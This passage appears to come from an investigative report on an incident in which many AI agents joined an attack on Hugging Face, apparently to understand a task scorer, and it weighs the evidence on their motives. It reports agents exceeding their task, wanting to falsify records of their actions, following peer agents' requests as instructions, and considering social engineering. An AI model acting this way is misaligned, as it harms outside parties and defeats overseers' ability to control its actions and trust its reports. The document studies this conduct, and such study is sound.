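Wijk and colleagues' conclusion is tentative. They had no time to check the labels carefully, and all 100 agents came from a single hour, so agents that joined later may have had other motives. The transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

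The chains of thought may be fairly candid in this case. Agents that were keen to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone logged that reasoning. They also rarely wrote about hiding from people. But the experiments with hints suggest that an agent that kept a motive out of its written reasoning would produce the same chains of thought.

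The best test would have been to run the agents again with the scorer's code provided from the start. If they had still attacked Hugging Face, the wish to understand the scorer would not have been enough to explain the attack. Nobody could try this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

#### One motive or many

The several hundred agents also did not all want the same thing. "They wanted to understand the scorer" describes the most common main motive and the aim of the projects that led to the attack, but an agent that joined because another agent assigned it a job may have had no view about the scorer. Some had only a vague hope of finding something useful to share. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

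Only 21 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining, but helpfulness seems to have mattered more than that figure suggests. Agents usually shared their discoveries even when doing so didn't help with their own task, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the rest. Some of these volunteers believed they had already failed, so they had less to lose.

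The transcripts also record how agents dealt with norms, which a policy graph would not capture. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access. The transcripts show that agent's desire, its opportunity to act and the objection that stopped it. Such restraint was rare, and over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in.

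METR had called for investigations of this kind to examine the motives behind an incident and how training and deployment had produced them. The terms agreed with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but not how the behaviour arose in training, so the origin of their motives remains unknown.
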